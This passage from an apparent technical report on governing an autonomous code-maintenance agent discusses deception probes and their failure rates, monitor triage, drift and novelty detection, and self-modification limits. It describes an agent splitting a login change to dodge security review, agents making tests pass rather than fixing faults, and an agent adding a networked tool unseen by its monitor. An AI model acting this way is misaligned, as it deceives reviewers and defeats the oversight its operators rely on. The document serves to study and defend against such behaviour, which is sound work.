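The builders find the weights by giving a model pairs of examples. Researchers at Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, introduced this method in 2025, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains it. In each pair, one example tells the model to pretend to be honest and the other tells it to pretend to be deceptive. Both continue with the same statement, such as "The blue whale is the...", which the builders supply. The builders record the activations but leave out the last five tokens, where the statement turns out to be true or false. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds the weights that best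 separate the two sets of activations. Because the statement is the same in both examples, the probe has to rely on the effect of the instruction. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) used this method with 306 pairs and averaged the probe's score over every token of the reasoning and the answer.

Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as an AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Natarajan and colleagues report that Apollo's probe scored above 0.96 on tests in which models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on an evaluation, although it was trained only on simple facts. But the probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses, and later work found that similar probes often flag fiction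 and role-play.

The method has not generalised as well as those first results suggested. When Natarajan and colleagues applied the default recipe to a smaller model on ten sets of deceptive and honest responses, the average AUROC was 0.689. On one set, where models under pressure contradicted facts they had learned, it was 0.374, worse than guessing. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for about 71% of the variation between probes. The best all-purpose wording raised the average only to 0.721. Choosing the best wording for each set after seeing the results raised it to 0.797, and probes built from examples of the same set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

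This is a reason for the maintenance company to build a probe for one specific fear, such as false reports about tests, using examples from its own agent's work. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to doubt that one probe will be enough. It reports between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions in a model's activations that carried information about deception. It also reports that probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but exceeded 90% accuracy on larger reasoning models.

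Even a well-matched probe can miss a lot when its false-alarm rate is kept tolerable. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested one on agents that falsified their work under pressure, and the probe achieved an AUROC of 0.979. But with the threshold set to flag 2% of innocent turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification, and at 1%, only 18.9%. Those false-alarm rates are per turn, so false alarms add up over a task. If the maintenance agent takes ten turns per task and the errors are independent, the 2% setting would flag 18% of sound tasks, or about 180 a day.

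The probe in *AgentDecept* read GLM-4.7-Flash's activations as that model processed transcripts from Gemini. A company without access to its agent's weights could do the same with an open model. But it would presumably lose the main advantage of a probe, because the open model's activations reflect how that model interprets the transcript and can't reveal what the agent didn't write down.

Further training can also make a probe misleading. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a study of four models in which reinforcement learning that did not target the probes lowered their average AUROC to 0.376 on material unlike their training data. The paper's own experiments suggest that the information may survive in a form the old probe misreads. In one setting, a probe built only from compliant examples scored near zero, meaning it ranked nearly every pair backwards, while one built from both compliant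 and deceptive examples scored 1.000. The company should therefore retest its probe after every model update and rebuild it if it fails.

A probe's alarm is also hard to check because it is only a score, whereas an engineer can read a trace flagged by a monitor and disagree with the monitor. It seems better to use a probe to choose which traces and changes an engineer should look at than to let it reduce the system's authority directly.

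### Reasoning that led to no act

Suppose the monitor finds a plan to mislead reviewers, but the agent never carries it out. It is harder to decide whether the agent should lose authority in this case than for the acts in the grading scale.

A plan to mislead reviewers is a reason to reduce the agent's autonomy because it makes the agent's clean review record less reassuring, which is also the reasoning behind the trigger table. The company would also be giving the same agent another 1,000 tasks tomorrow. In the Hugging Face attack, a monitor that acted on the agents' reasoning could have stopped those that knowingly joined before they did any damage.

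However, an agent that considers a bad option and rejects it is doing what its principals want, and such reasoning is common. In Das and colleagues' study, the agents that had not modified themselves had no safety failures in the main comparison, yet the model that annotated the traces judged that 20.8% of their traces overrode a safety boundary at some point. A trigger that reduced authority for each of those would have penalised many agents that behaved safely. It would also give engineers a motive to remove the sentences that set it off, for instance by rewriting the agent's instructions.

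The company can resolve much of this disagreement by asking what prevented the act. If the agent wrote "I could delete the test, but that would leave the fault in place" and repaired the code, it should keep its authority. If it tried to merge a disguised change and an unrelated crash stopped it, the company should treat the case as a near miss and grade it as though the merge had gone through. An agent that wrote "I could delete the test, but the log would show it" and then left the test alone is an intermediate case. It acted correctly, but its reason won't apply when there is no log. That seems to justify a closer look at similar tasks, but not a demotion.

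One unconfirmed thought can still justify a mild response, such as holding one action until someone has read the reasoning trace. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful when the response takes few resources, such as having the model try again.

### A flagged trace, from alarm to decision

The maintenance company requires a security review for any login change of more than 200 lines. One night, the agent needs to alter 240 lines of login code, and its trace reads, "Three changes of 80 lines each. None of them goes to security." The second model flags this before the agent merges anything, because the company runs the monitor after the agent reasons and before it acts. A monitor that read traces the next morning would flag the plan too late to stop the merge.

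The system holds all three changes but does not yet reduce the agent's authority, so the agent continues its other tasks. If the monitor is as accurate as METR's and one task in 10,000 contains a real plan of this kind, the chance that the alarm is real is about 0.26%. That is high enough to justify ten minutes of an engineer's time by the earlier calculation, but far too low to justify stopping the agent for a day.

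In the morning, an engineer reads the trace beside the changes. An innocent explanation is quite possible, because the company also asks for changes under 100 lines and the agent may only have been noting how the review rule applied. The engineer then checks the agent's merge descriptions. If they are labeled "part 1 of 3" and so on, anyone could have seen that the pieces belonged together. In that case, the engineer sends the full set to security, records a false alarm, and asks for the rule to cover related changes as a group.

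If the agent instead described the pieces as unrelated tidying, its descriptions contradict its reasoning trace, and the engineer can confirm a plan to deceive. The agent and every copy with the same instructions and tools may then only propose changes. Engineers also check its earlier merges to the login code for other changes it split to avoid review. If it made 40 such merges in the past three months, checking them takes a little under seven hours.

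## Situations unlike those the system was tested in

Suppose the company buys a smaller software firm that also writes in Python, then assigns the maintenance agent to the firm's code. None of the trial tasks involved this code, but the trigger table's check for unlisted languages won't flag it because Python is on the list. The company therefore needs another way to notice that the work has changed.

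### Three ways the work can change

Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the relationship between the input, *X*, and the right response, *Y*, has changed. For a coding agent, *X* might be a failing test and the surrounding code, and *Y* the cause of the failure, which the agent should fix.

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right response to any given input stays the same. For example, the acquired firm's files may be older and much longer than the company's, so the agent sees inputs that were rare in the trial, but the correct fix for a missing bracket is still to add it.

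In a label shift, some answers become correct more or less often, while the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. Suppose a faulty library causes 5% of failing tests, and a certain error message appears in 80% of those cases and in 20% of all others. When the message appears, there is about a 17% chance that the library is to blame. Then a supplier releases a bad version, and the library's share of failures rises to 40%. The chance that the library is to blame when the message appears is now about 73%, so an agent that still searches the company's own code first will usually look in the wrong place.

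The correct answer to a request can also change, which many researchers call concept shift. If the security team bans the method the company has always used to store passwords, the same request that the agent handled correctly on Monday has a different correct answer on Friday. A monitor that checks only inputs cannot detect this. The people who change the rule know about it, so the company can require them to list the kinds of task it affects.

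Real changes seldom fit one category. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give the example of medical diagnosis, in which an epidemic changes how common a disease is while mutations change its symptoms. They also point out that nobody can verify the assumptions behind the categories. The purchase could easily bring all three kinds of change in the same week, so the company's triggers should not depend on identifying the kind of change.

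### Four ways to flag an unfamiliar task

Like other monitors, novelty detectors produce a score, and they differ in what they measure.

The simplest detector uses low confidence. Suppose a small model sorts failing tests into three causes: a library, a date or a permission. It gives each cause a raw score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 become about 94%, 5% and 2%. The detector flags the task if the largest probability is below, say, 70%. This method can miss unfamiliar cases because the three probabilities must add up to 100% even when the real cause is none of the three. If a full disk produces an error that mentions writing to a file, the model may assign a 94% probability to a permission problem.

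A second detector measures how far a new task is from the tasks in the trial. The company runs every trial task through a model and records the activations at one of its later layers, which gives each task a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. It does the same for the new task and flags it if it is far from, for instance, the tenth-nearest trial task. This catches some inputs about which the model is wrongly confident, but only if the layer represents the difference that matters. For example, two files that handle time zones differently may have nearly the same position.

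A third detector checks for disagreement among five small models, which the company trains on the same trial data from different random starting points. All five have to fit that data, so they tend to agree on similar tasks but can disagree on others. If three attribute a fault to a library and two attribute it to a date, the task goes to an engineer. Models with the same data and design can also make the same mistake, which the detector then misses. Few companies can train a large language model five times, so for the agent itself the company would probably have to compare models from different developers, or several attempts by one model.

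None of these scores comes with a natural threshold, and conformal p-values supply one. The company sets aside some trial tasks that it did not use to build the detector and scores them. If there are *n* of them, and *k* score at least as high as the new task, then

*p* = (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1).

Suppose the company sets aside 99 tasks and uses the distance score. A new task is farther away than all but two of them, so *p* = 3/100, or 0.03. If the new task came from the same source as the other 99, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance of a *p* of 0.05 or less would be at most 5%. This holds for any score, even a poor one, however the scores are distributed.

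The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the detector will catch anything. The 5% is an average over possible sets of 99 tasks, and for the particular set the company chose, there is about a one in ten chance that the real rate is above 8%. Even at 5%, 1,000 tasks a day would produce 50 false alarms, which would take more than eight hours to read. To reduce that to one a day, the company needs a threshold of 0.001 and therefore at least 999 tasks set aside, because *p* can never be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1).

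### Why these detectors fail

A more ambitious approach is to train a model that estimates how likely any input is, and to flag the unlikely ones. This failed for the image models described in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). Models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to animals and vehicles. The paper's analysis suggests that the models had learned low-level statistics, such as how smooth an image is, rather than what the image shows. For one class of model, the problem would persist whatever values training gave its parameters.

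Part of the explanation is that the most likely single input may not resemble a typical one. In a standard bell curve with 1,000 dimensions, for example, density is highest at the centre, but almost every sample falls about 32 units from it because small deviations in 1,000 directions add up. A point at the centre would therefore have a higher likelihood than any real sample, even though it looks nothing like one.

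One remedy is to flag inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tried this on groups of images, but it failed on some pairs of image collections. For a model trained on celebrity faces, the CIFAR photographs scored as more typical than new pictures of faces, so any threshold that rejected the photographs would have rejected the faces too. Two other kinds of model did not show such a dramatic overlap, so a detector that works with one model may need to be tested again with another.

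There are also limits that no design can remove. In the 2022 paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues asked when an algorithm that sees only familiar examples can learn to recognise unfamiliar ones. Learning here means that, as the number of examples grows, the detector's error approaches the lowest possible, whatever share of future inputs is unfamiliar. They proved that this is impossible when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap and there are rules that would handle each kind perfectly on its own.

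For example, suppose 30% of the acquired firm's tasks look exactly like tasks from the trial, and tasks of this kind make up 10% of the company's own work. If the detector treats them as familiar, it misses 30% of the firm's tasks. If it treats them as unfamiliar, it wrongly flags 10% of the company's. Treating them as familiar produces fewer errors when the firm supplies less than a quarter of all tasks, and treating them as unfamiliar produces fewer when it supplies more. The trial data contain no information about what the firm's share will be, so no amount of trial data can determine which policy to use.

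Fang and colleagues proved a second impossibility result that holds even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. It applies to detectors of limited complexity that can flag any input and can accept infinitely many. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extended the result to detectors of any complexity, even if the number of examples needed is allowed to vary from case to case. Any finite set of trial tasks leaves gaps, and infinitely many arrangements of familiar and unfamiliar tasks in those gaps would fit the same trial.

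But Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that detection becomes possible if every unfamiliar input is more than some fixed distance from every familiar one. The detector can then reject any task that is farther than that distance from all the trial tasks. It never accepts an unfamiliar task, and its false alarms become rarer as the trial grows. This may be why distance detectors do reasonably well on standard tests, where the unfamiliar images often differ plainly from the familiar ones. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) conclude in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, a longer version of the earlier work, that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

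Code in a programming language new to the company is probably different enough from the code used in testing for a detector to flag it, though a file-type check is more reliable. Python that looks ordinary but follows a different convention, such as recording times in local time where the company uses UTC, is more worrying. A detector will probably accept it, and the agent may then corrupt every date it handles.

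### Following the harm instead of the novelty

Even a perfect novelty detector would make a poor trigger by itself, because most new things are harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a model that cleanly separates two classes of input and performs just as well after one class's share falls from 70% to 30%. An alarm about that change would waste an engineer's time or prompt a needless retraining. They argue that the alarm should sound only when the model's error has risen by more than an amount its owners chose beforehand.

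In their test, the company first uses the trial to calculate an upper bound on the agent's original error rate. It then calculates a lower bound on the current rate and updates it as results arrive. The test raises an alarm when the lower bound on the current rate exceeds the upper bound on the original one by more than the tolerance. The lower bound has to stay valid however often someone checks it, as in the sequential tests described earlier. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

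Suppose engineers reviewed 5,000 changes in the trial and corrected 3% of them. The upper bound on the original correction rate is about 3.5%, and adding a tolerance of two percentage points sets the alarm level at 5.5%. If the agent's changes to the firm's code then need correction 15% of the time, a sequential test designed to detect that rate will sound the alarm after about 60 reviewed changes. Smaller harms take longer to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that a related test also has a shorter expected delay when the shift is more harmful, as a trigger should.

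However, someone has to know the right answers. Once the agent merges its own changes, nobody reviews them routinely, so the company has to pay engineers to check a sample. If they check 50 random changes a day and the firm supplies a tenth of all tasks, the overall correction rate rises only from 3% to 4.2%. That is below the alarm level, so the problem on the firm's code could continue for months without an alarm. If the engineers instead check all 100 of the firm's tasks each day and test them as a separate group, the alarm should sound within the first day, after about ten hours of reading.

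Novelty detectors can pick out the tasks worth checking. A high novelty score leads to a review, and the system loses authority if its errors are proven to have risen. However, novelty alone should be enough to require approval for work in which a single mistake could do serious and permanent damage, such as deleting records from an unfamiliar database.

### Comparing recent behaviour with a baseline

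A company that can't check enough of an agent's answers can still check whether the agent is working differently from before. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring framework from the bank Barclays that does this. For each goal an agent pursues, the framework records how often the agent uses each tool and the order in which it takes its steps. It then uses this record as a baseline for comparison with the agent's recent activity.

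One of its measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To compare two sets of proportions, *P* and *Q*, the program averages them to get *M*, measures how far each is from *M*, and takes the mean:

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*).

Jensen-Shannon divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of proportions differ. With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 for identical proportions to 1 for proportions with no overlap. Suppose that when the maintenance agent repaired tests during the trial, 60% of its actions read files, 30% edited them and 10% ran the tests. Last week the figures were 60%, 38% and 2%. The divergence is only 0.024, although the agent has largely stopped testing its work. To interpret that number, the company has to compare it with the divergence between ordinary weeks.

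Separate baselines for each goal prevent false alarms. A week of library updates would look very different from a week of test repairs, and a single baseline would treat that difference as drift. Even within one goal, the baseline has to describe a range of behaviour, and one odd run is weak evidence of drift. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) note in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that an agent may take different steps each time it does the same task, and that they have seen anything from a handful of steps to thousands.

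The company also has to decide whether to update the baseline. Suppose the share of test runs falls by a twentieth of its value every week. After six months it has dropped from 10% to under 3%, but a comparison with a baseline refreshed weekly would never show more than a tiny change. Keeping a fixed copy from the trial solves this, but also flags every improvement in how the agent works. Wang and colleagues treat drift as a risk factor rather than a violation, so a persistent change leads to closer monitoring, a review of permissions or a human check. That seems right, since a change in behaviour may be a sensible response to a change in the work.

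The evidence that such monitoring works is weak. Wang and colleagues report that their whole framework detected 99.81% of violations in 1,033 scenarios, but they do not give a separate figure for drift. A language model wrote the scenarios to contain violations, and another instance judged the results. They also define the false-positive rate as a share of detections rather than of sound runs, so a company can't use it to predict how many false alarms to expect in a day of ordinary work. The false alarms in Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation suggest there could be many.

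The evidence on how quickly agents drift also comes mostly from simulation. Marín and Chaudhary cite a study by Rath of 847 simulated workflows, in which task success fell by 42% and the decline typically began after 73 interactions. If each of the maintenance agent's tasks counted as one interaction, the agent would reach that point in under two hours. An agent that starts each task with an empty context might never reach it, so clearing the context between tasks is an easy precaution if the simulation is even roughly right.

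Marín and Chaudhary also describe work by Shapira and colleagues, who ran live agents in a laboratory for two weeks while people tried to make them fail. One group of agents fell into a loop that lasted nine days. A baseline for resource use should catch such a loop on the first day. In another case, agents complied with unauthorised requests and disclosed 124 email records, which a drift monitor might classify as normal email activity. These cases show what can go wrong, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results still need confirmation in live production.

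### Skill that survives when the goal does not

An agent can also do harm in a new situation by working exactly as it did before. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, define goal misgeneralisation as pursuing a substitute objective that matched the real one in training but diverges from it in use. Their example is an agent that sends spam to maximise replies to its emails.

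Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2022 with a video game. They trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right-hand end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before and often passing the coin. Collecting the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward during training, so no one could have told from the training record which of the two the agent had learned.

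The maintenance agent's trial has the same gap. If the company's tests are good, an agent that repairs faults and an agent that only makes tests pass will do nearly the same things, and both will have an acceptance rate near 97%. The acquired firm's tests may be so poor that code can pass them without working. An agent that only makes tests pass will then do so easily and with high confidence. Five models with the same training may all have learned to make tests pass instead of repairing faults, in which case they will agree. The agent's tool use may also match the baseline. Marín and Chaudhary list this kind of failure, goal misgeneralisation, among those that their three measures of hidden risk may not cover.

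The company has to check whether the agent has learned to repair faults or only to pass tests before relying on it. It could write 50 tasks in which the two require different changes, for instance because the test itself is wrong, and see which the agent does. Writing them takes imagination, because an engineer has to guess which substitutes for the intended goal the agent might have learned. When conditions change from those in the trial, the same engineer can look for things that went together in the trial but no longer do. Here, passing the tests no longer reliably means that the code works, so engineers should judge the agent's first changes to the company's code by whether the software works.

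### When the words in a rule stop fitting

An agent's goal can be sound but stated in words that become ambiguous in a new setting. Suppose a company tests an agent on its own code, where documentation is text that people read and no program runs, and then lets the agent merge documentation changes without review. The company later uses the agent on the code of a firm it has acquired. That firm's documentation contains examples that a program executes every time it builds the software, so a careless edit can break a release. The original rule doesn't specify whether the agent may merge changes to any file in the documentation folder or only to files that no program runs, because in the trial these were the same files.

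Some alignment researchers call this model splintering. A rule refers to features of a simplified picture of the world, such as "documentation" or "customer". When someone moves to a more detailed picture, one old feature may split into several new ones. There are then several natural ways to extend the rule, which give the same result in every past case but different results in new ones. The move can come from a change in the world, as here, or in the agent's understanding.

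This differs from an ordinary gap in the agent's knowledge because the engineers may not know the answer either. Five of them might disagree about whether the firm's files count as documentation, and asking more would not help. Whoever owns the rule has to decide what it was for. The rule was presumably meant to exempt changes that can't break anything, so files that a program runs should need review.

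The company can turn this into a trigger by writing down two or three readings of each important rule and having a program apply all of them. If a file is documentation on one reading and code on another, the program holds the change and sends the question to the owner. Until the owner answers, the agent may act only where every reading allows it. This trigger catches only disagreements between readings that someone thought to write down, but it needs no statistics and doesn't interrupt the agent when the readings agree.

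### Asking for help when unsure

In the examples so far, the company detects the unfamiliar situation. An agent can also notice its own uncertainty and ask for help, and there is a mathematical theory of how safe this could make it.

In 2020, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter published a result about an idealised agent that keeps a set of models of the world that fit its experience, and judges every plan by how badly it would turn out in the worst of them. The agent can also hand any decision to a mentor, such as a human. If nobody has ever wiped a certain server, the agent can't rule out that wiping it would be a disaster, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent leaves it alone. Cohen and Hutter proved that such an agent never causes an event of a kind that has not happened before, with a probability its designers can set as close to 1 as they like. In the long run it does at least as well as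 the mentor, and the chance that it asks for help on any given step falls to zero.

The proof assumes that the agent's set of models includes the real world and is rich enough to include the feared disasters. The agent also needs far more computing power than anyone has, so the result is only a standard to aim at. The guarantee doesn't rule out harm that has a precedent, such as wiping servers if the mentor has done so before.

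Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell later asked how much help an agent needs when a single mistake can be final. In their setting, each decision has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to keep the product of those chances high. An agent that is 99.9% safe on each task has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 tasks without catastrophe. They proved that, in general, an agent must either keep asking a mentor about a fixed share of its decisions forever or face near-certain catastrophe, because the mentor's past answers may give no information about the next case.

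They also found two conditions under which the agent can do much better. The mentor's way of deciding has to be regular enough for a program to learn in the standard setting, where mistakes are not final, and an answer about one input has to carry over to similar inputs. When both conditions hold, there is a method whose shortfall against the mentor and rate of asking the mentor both shrink towards zero as the number of decisions grows.

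The second condition raises the problem of detecting novelty again. If two files look alike to the agent but use different time conventions, it will apply its answer about one to the other without asking. An agent whose goal has misgeneralised has no reason to ask either, because it isn't unsure of anything. The company therefore can't leave the decision to ask entirely to the agent. The file-type check, the distance score and the competing readings of a rule should each be able to force a request, even if the agent reports no doubt.

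The mentor must also be available and give correct answers. Electric Elves and Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed that people may not reply, or may approve something dangerous. After buying the firm, the company should expect most of the questions in the first few weeks. If the agent asks about all 100 of the firm's tasks each day, engineers will spend about 17 hours a day answering, at the usual ten minutes per question. As the questions become rarer, engineers should keep checking a few of the tasks the agent did not ask about, because the agent may have stopped noticing the differences rather than learned the new code.

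## Changes the system makes to its own decision-making

The maintenance agent saves some of the engineers' answers to its questions about the acquired firm's code so that it won't have to ask again. Each saved answer also changes how the agent will decide later tasks. After a few hundred of them, the agent that merges code differs somewhat from the one that passed the trial. Shajari does not presume that the agent keeps its authority after such a change just because it has the same name and credentials. The company has to find out what changed, decide whether its grant of authority covers the change, and if not, test the changed agent.

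### What can change and how to notice it

An agent's decisions depend on its model and on everything the model reads or uses while it works.

| What changes | Example | How the company can notice | What this may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A supplier updates the model | A digest of the weights or, for a rented model, the version number and a fixed set of test tasks | An unannounced update whose effects the test tasks don't reach |
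| Instructions | The agent rewrites its checklist for merging | A digest, which a program compares before each task | Whether the new wording matters |
| Memory | The agent saves a note | A log of every write, with the text and its source | Notes the agent keeps somewhere else, such as in a code comment |
| Skills | The agent stores a script for updating libraries and reuses it | A digest, plus tests of the script | Faults that appear only when the agent reuses the script in a new setting |
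| Tools | The agent gets a new test runner | A list of tools with a digest of each | A remote service that changes behind an unchanged tool |
| Subordinate agents | The agent starts a second agent to prepare releases | A log of each start, with the new agent's instructions and permissions | Agents that the second agent starts elsewhere |

A digest is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file will almost certainly change the digest. Digests take very little computing, but they show only that a file changed. A write log also records what changed and where the change came from.

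When the company can't see what changed, it can only test the system's behaviour. Suppose it gives a rented model the same 200 tasks every morning, and the model normally fails six. If the model fails 20 one morning, the supplier has almost certainly changed something, because chance alone would produce that many failures less than once in 100,000 mornings. But an update that raised the failure rate from 3% to 4% would add only about two failures, which is within normal daily variation.

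### Why a system cannot certify its own successor

Engineers would save a lot of time if the agent could check its own changes and keep only the good ones. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) examines when an ideal agent would choose well. It compares three agents that differ in how they judge a future in which they have changed. Suppose engineers now accept 97% of each agent's changes, each agent measures its success by that share, and each could edit itself so that every task counts as a success.

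A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by the measure it will have at that time. It would score 100% after the edit, so it makes the edit. An "ignorant" agent uses its present measure but ignores how the edit would change its later behaviour. It expects 97% either way, so it may or may not make the edit. A "realistic" agent also uses its present measure, but predicts that it would stop trying after the edit. It expects that engineers would then accept almost nothing it produced, so it refuses the edit.

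The realistic agent makes only changes that do no harm by its current measure. This helps its principals only if that measure is right. If the maintenance agent has learned to make tests pass instead of fixing faults, it will approve a successor with the same habit and reject one that engineers have corrected. The result also assumes perfect rationality. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak later showed that self-modification can make the performance of an agent with limited rationality deteriorate exponentially, and can gradually misalign an agent that started out aligned.

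In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a different difficulty for agents that accept only what they can prove. They asked how such an agent could approve a successor much like itself, which would approve another, and so on. According to the LessWrong entry on *tiling agents*, trusting the later agents would mean having a formal proof that whatever they conclude is true.

Suppose an agent acts only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. Now suppose it is designing a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't check the successor's actions one by one because it doesn't yet know what they will be. It knows only that the successor will have proved each of them safe. It therefore has to prove in general that any action that can be proved safe from these axioms really is safe.

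A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that an agent with consistent axioms cannot use them to prove that everything they prove is true. According to the theorem, if a set of axioms can prove "if these axioms prove *S*, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S*. Let *S* be "deleting the customer database is safe". An agent that could prove the quoted statement for every *S* could prove it for this one, and by Löb's theorem it could then prove that deleting the database is safe. The same argument works for any other *S*, so the axioms would prove everything, including falsehoods.

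An agent with consistent axioms can't prove that a successor with the same axioms is trustworthy. It can prove this for a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could approve only a still weaker one. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around it but considered it only partly solved.

Later work has tried other approaches. One commenter on the LessWrong discussion *seeking collaborators* has lost interest in using Löb's theorem because results about probabilities seem strong enough. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* cites a theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport that a certain kind of agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The theorem assumes that the agent has coherent beliefs and knows all their logical consequences, which no real system does.

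The maintenance agent doesn't prove anything before it acts, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But if it misjudges how much a security check matters, it will misjudge a note about that check in the same way. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, therefore require evidence from sources that the changed agent does not control, and they count sources by who controls them rather than by name. Approval from three reviewing agents that the maintenance agent had started and instructed would not count.

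### Changes that a grant survives

In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) describe a coding agent that has permission to diagnose a failing test. While it works, the agent saves a tool's output as a standing rule, replaces the local test program with one that uses the network, and hands the release to a subordinate agent. The paper uses this example to show how permissions can pass to a system that the user never evaluated.

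In this model, the user who issues a grant of authority fixes its authority ceiling, the starting authority beneath that ceiling, and a transition envelope, which lists the kinds of change under which the grant remains valid. If a change is not on the list, the monitor suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action, even if the agent's permissions have not grown. For example, moving the maintenance agent to another supplier's model leaves its permissions unchanged, but the company never approved that model for the job.

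If the change is on the list, the grant continues and the ceiling limits what the agent may do next. Let *P*<sub>prop</sub> be the set of permissions that the software proposes for the changed agent and *B* the ceiling. The agent receives

*P* = *P*<sub>prop</sub> ∩ *B*,

which means only the permissions that are in both sets. If the ceiling covers opening and merging changes, and the software proposes opening, merging and deploying, the agent may open and merge. The software can reduce authority freely, but it needs evidence to increase it, and no evidence can raise *B*. Only a new grant can do that.

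Zhang and Zhang sort the changes a monitor should look for into six classes.

| Class | Example for the maintenance agent | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | A new model, instruction, skill or note in memory | Test the agent again; continue only if the change is of an approved kind |
| Capability | A test runner that sends results to an outside service | Recalculate what the agent can affect; restrict it or request a new grant |
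| Delegation | A subordinate agent that prepares releases | Give it only the authority its part of the task needs |
| Task or phase | The agent finishes testing and starts to deploy | Tie permissions to the phase |
| Trust context | Text from a web page becomes a lasting instruction | Record the source; review before any high-impact action |
| Enforcement | Someone loosens the sandbox or an approval rule | Stop until somebody outside the agent's authority approves the update |

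The classes overlap. For example, a note that the agent copies from a web page into its memory changes both its control state and its trust context. A monitor is most likely to miss a change of phase, because the agent, its memory and its tools can all stay the same while the consequences of a mistake become much worse.

The company still has to decide how broad the list should be. It could suspend the grant whenever any digest changes, but an agent that saves five notes a day would lose its authority five times a day. If it watched only the list of tools, it would miss changes to memory, subordinate agents, phases and enforcement. Zhang and Zhang have no data on how often grants go stale or how often a given list would cause needless suspensions, so the company would have to measure both on its own agent.

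### Why a change cannot raise the ceiling

Zhang and Zhang prove that, under certain conditions, no series of changes can give an agent effects beyond the ceilings its users have issued. For an action *a* in state *S*, let Req(*a*) be the effects that the monitor has verified as part of the request, and Eff(*S*, *a*) the effects the action really has. Then

Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*) ⊆ *P* ⊆ *B*,

where ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. The action has no effects beyond those in the request, by assumption. The monitor admits only requests that fit within the present authority, and the software never lets that authority exceed the ceiling. So every effect of the action lies within the ceiling, whatever the agent has become.

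The proof is short because the assumptions do most of the work:

- Every protected effect has to pass through the monitor.
- The verified request must include everything the action will do.
- A subordinate agent's authority has to stay within a ceiling that a user issued.
- The agent must have no means of altering the monitor.

If any of these is false, the guarantee can fail completely. In Zhang and Zhang's counterexample, a grant covers local tests but not network access. The agent's software then reloads its settings and adds a networked tool without notifying the monitor. When the agent asks to run a test, the request mentions only a local test, so the monitor approves it, and the output goes to an outside server. The monitor will approve every later test of this kind too. It would have suspended the grant if the software had reported the new tool.

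Changes that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. One permitted change might add a library and another might edit a configuration file, and together they might open a route to the network. Zhang and Zhang call this compositional drift and regard it as the main problem their model leaves open. Besides checking each change against the list, the maintenance company should therefore have a program work out what the agent can reach after each change.

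### Planned changes in medical and European law

Regulators already use something like a transition envelope. In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law lets the maker submit a predetermined change control plan instead. Under FDA guidance for AI devices, the plan should describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing each one, including the result it must achieve, and assess the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application if it follows the protocol.

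The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count.

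After an unforeseen change, Zhang and Zhang's monitor suspends the grant at once. The AI Act first requires someone to judge whether the change affects compliance or purpose, and the FDA's rules require someone to judge whether it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. These judgements avoid needless interruptions, but a program can't easily make them, and an agent that does a task every 86 seconds may do a lot of work before a person decides.

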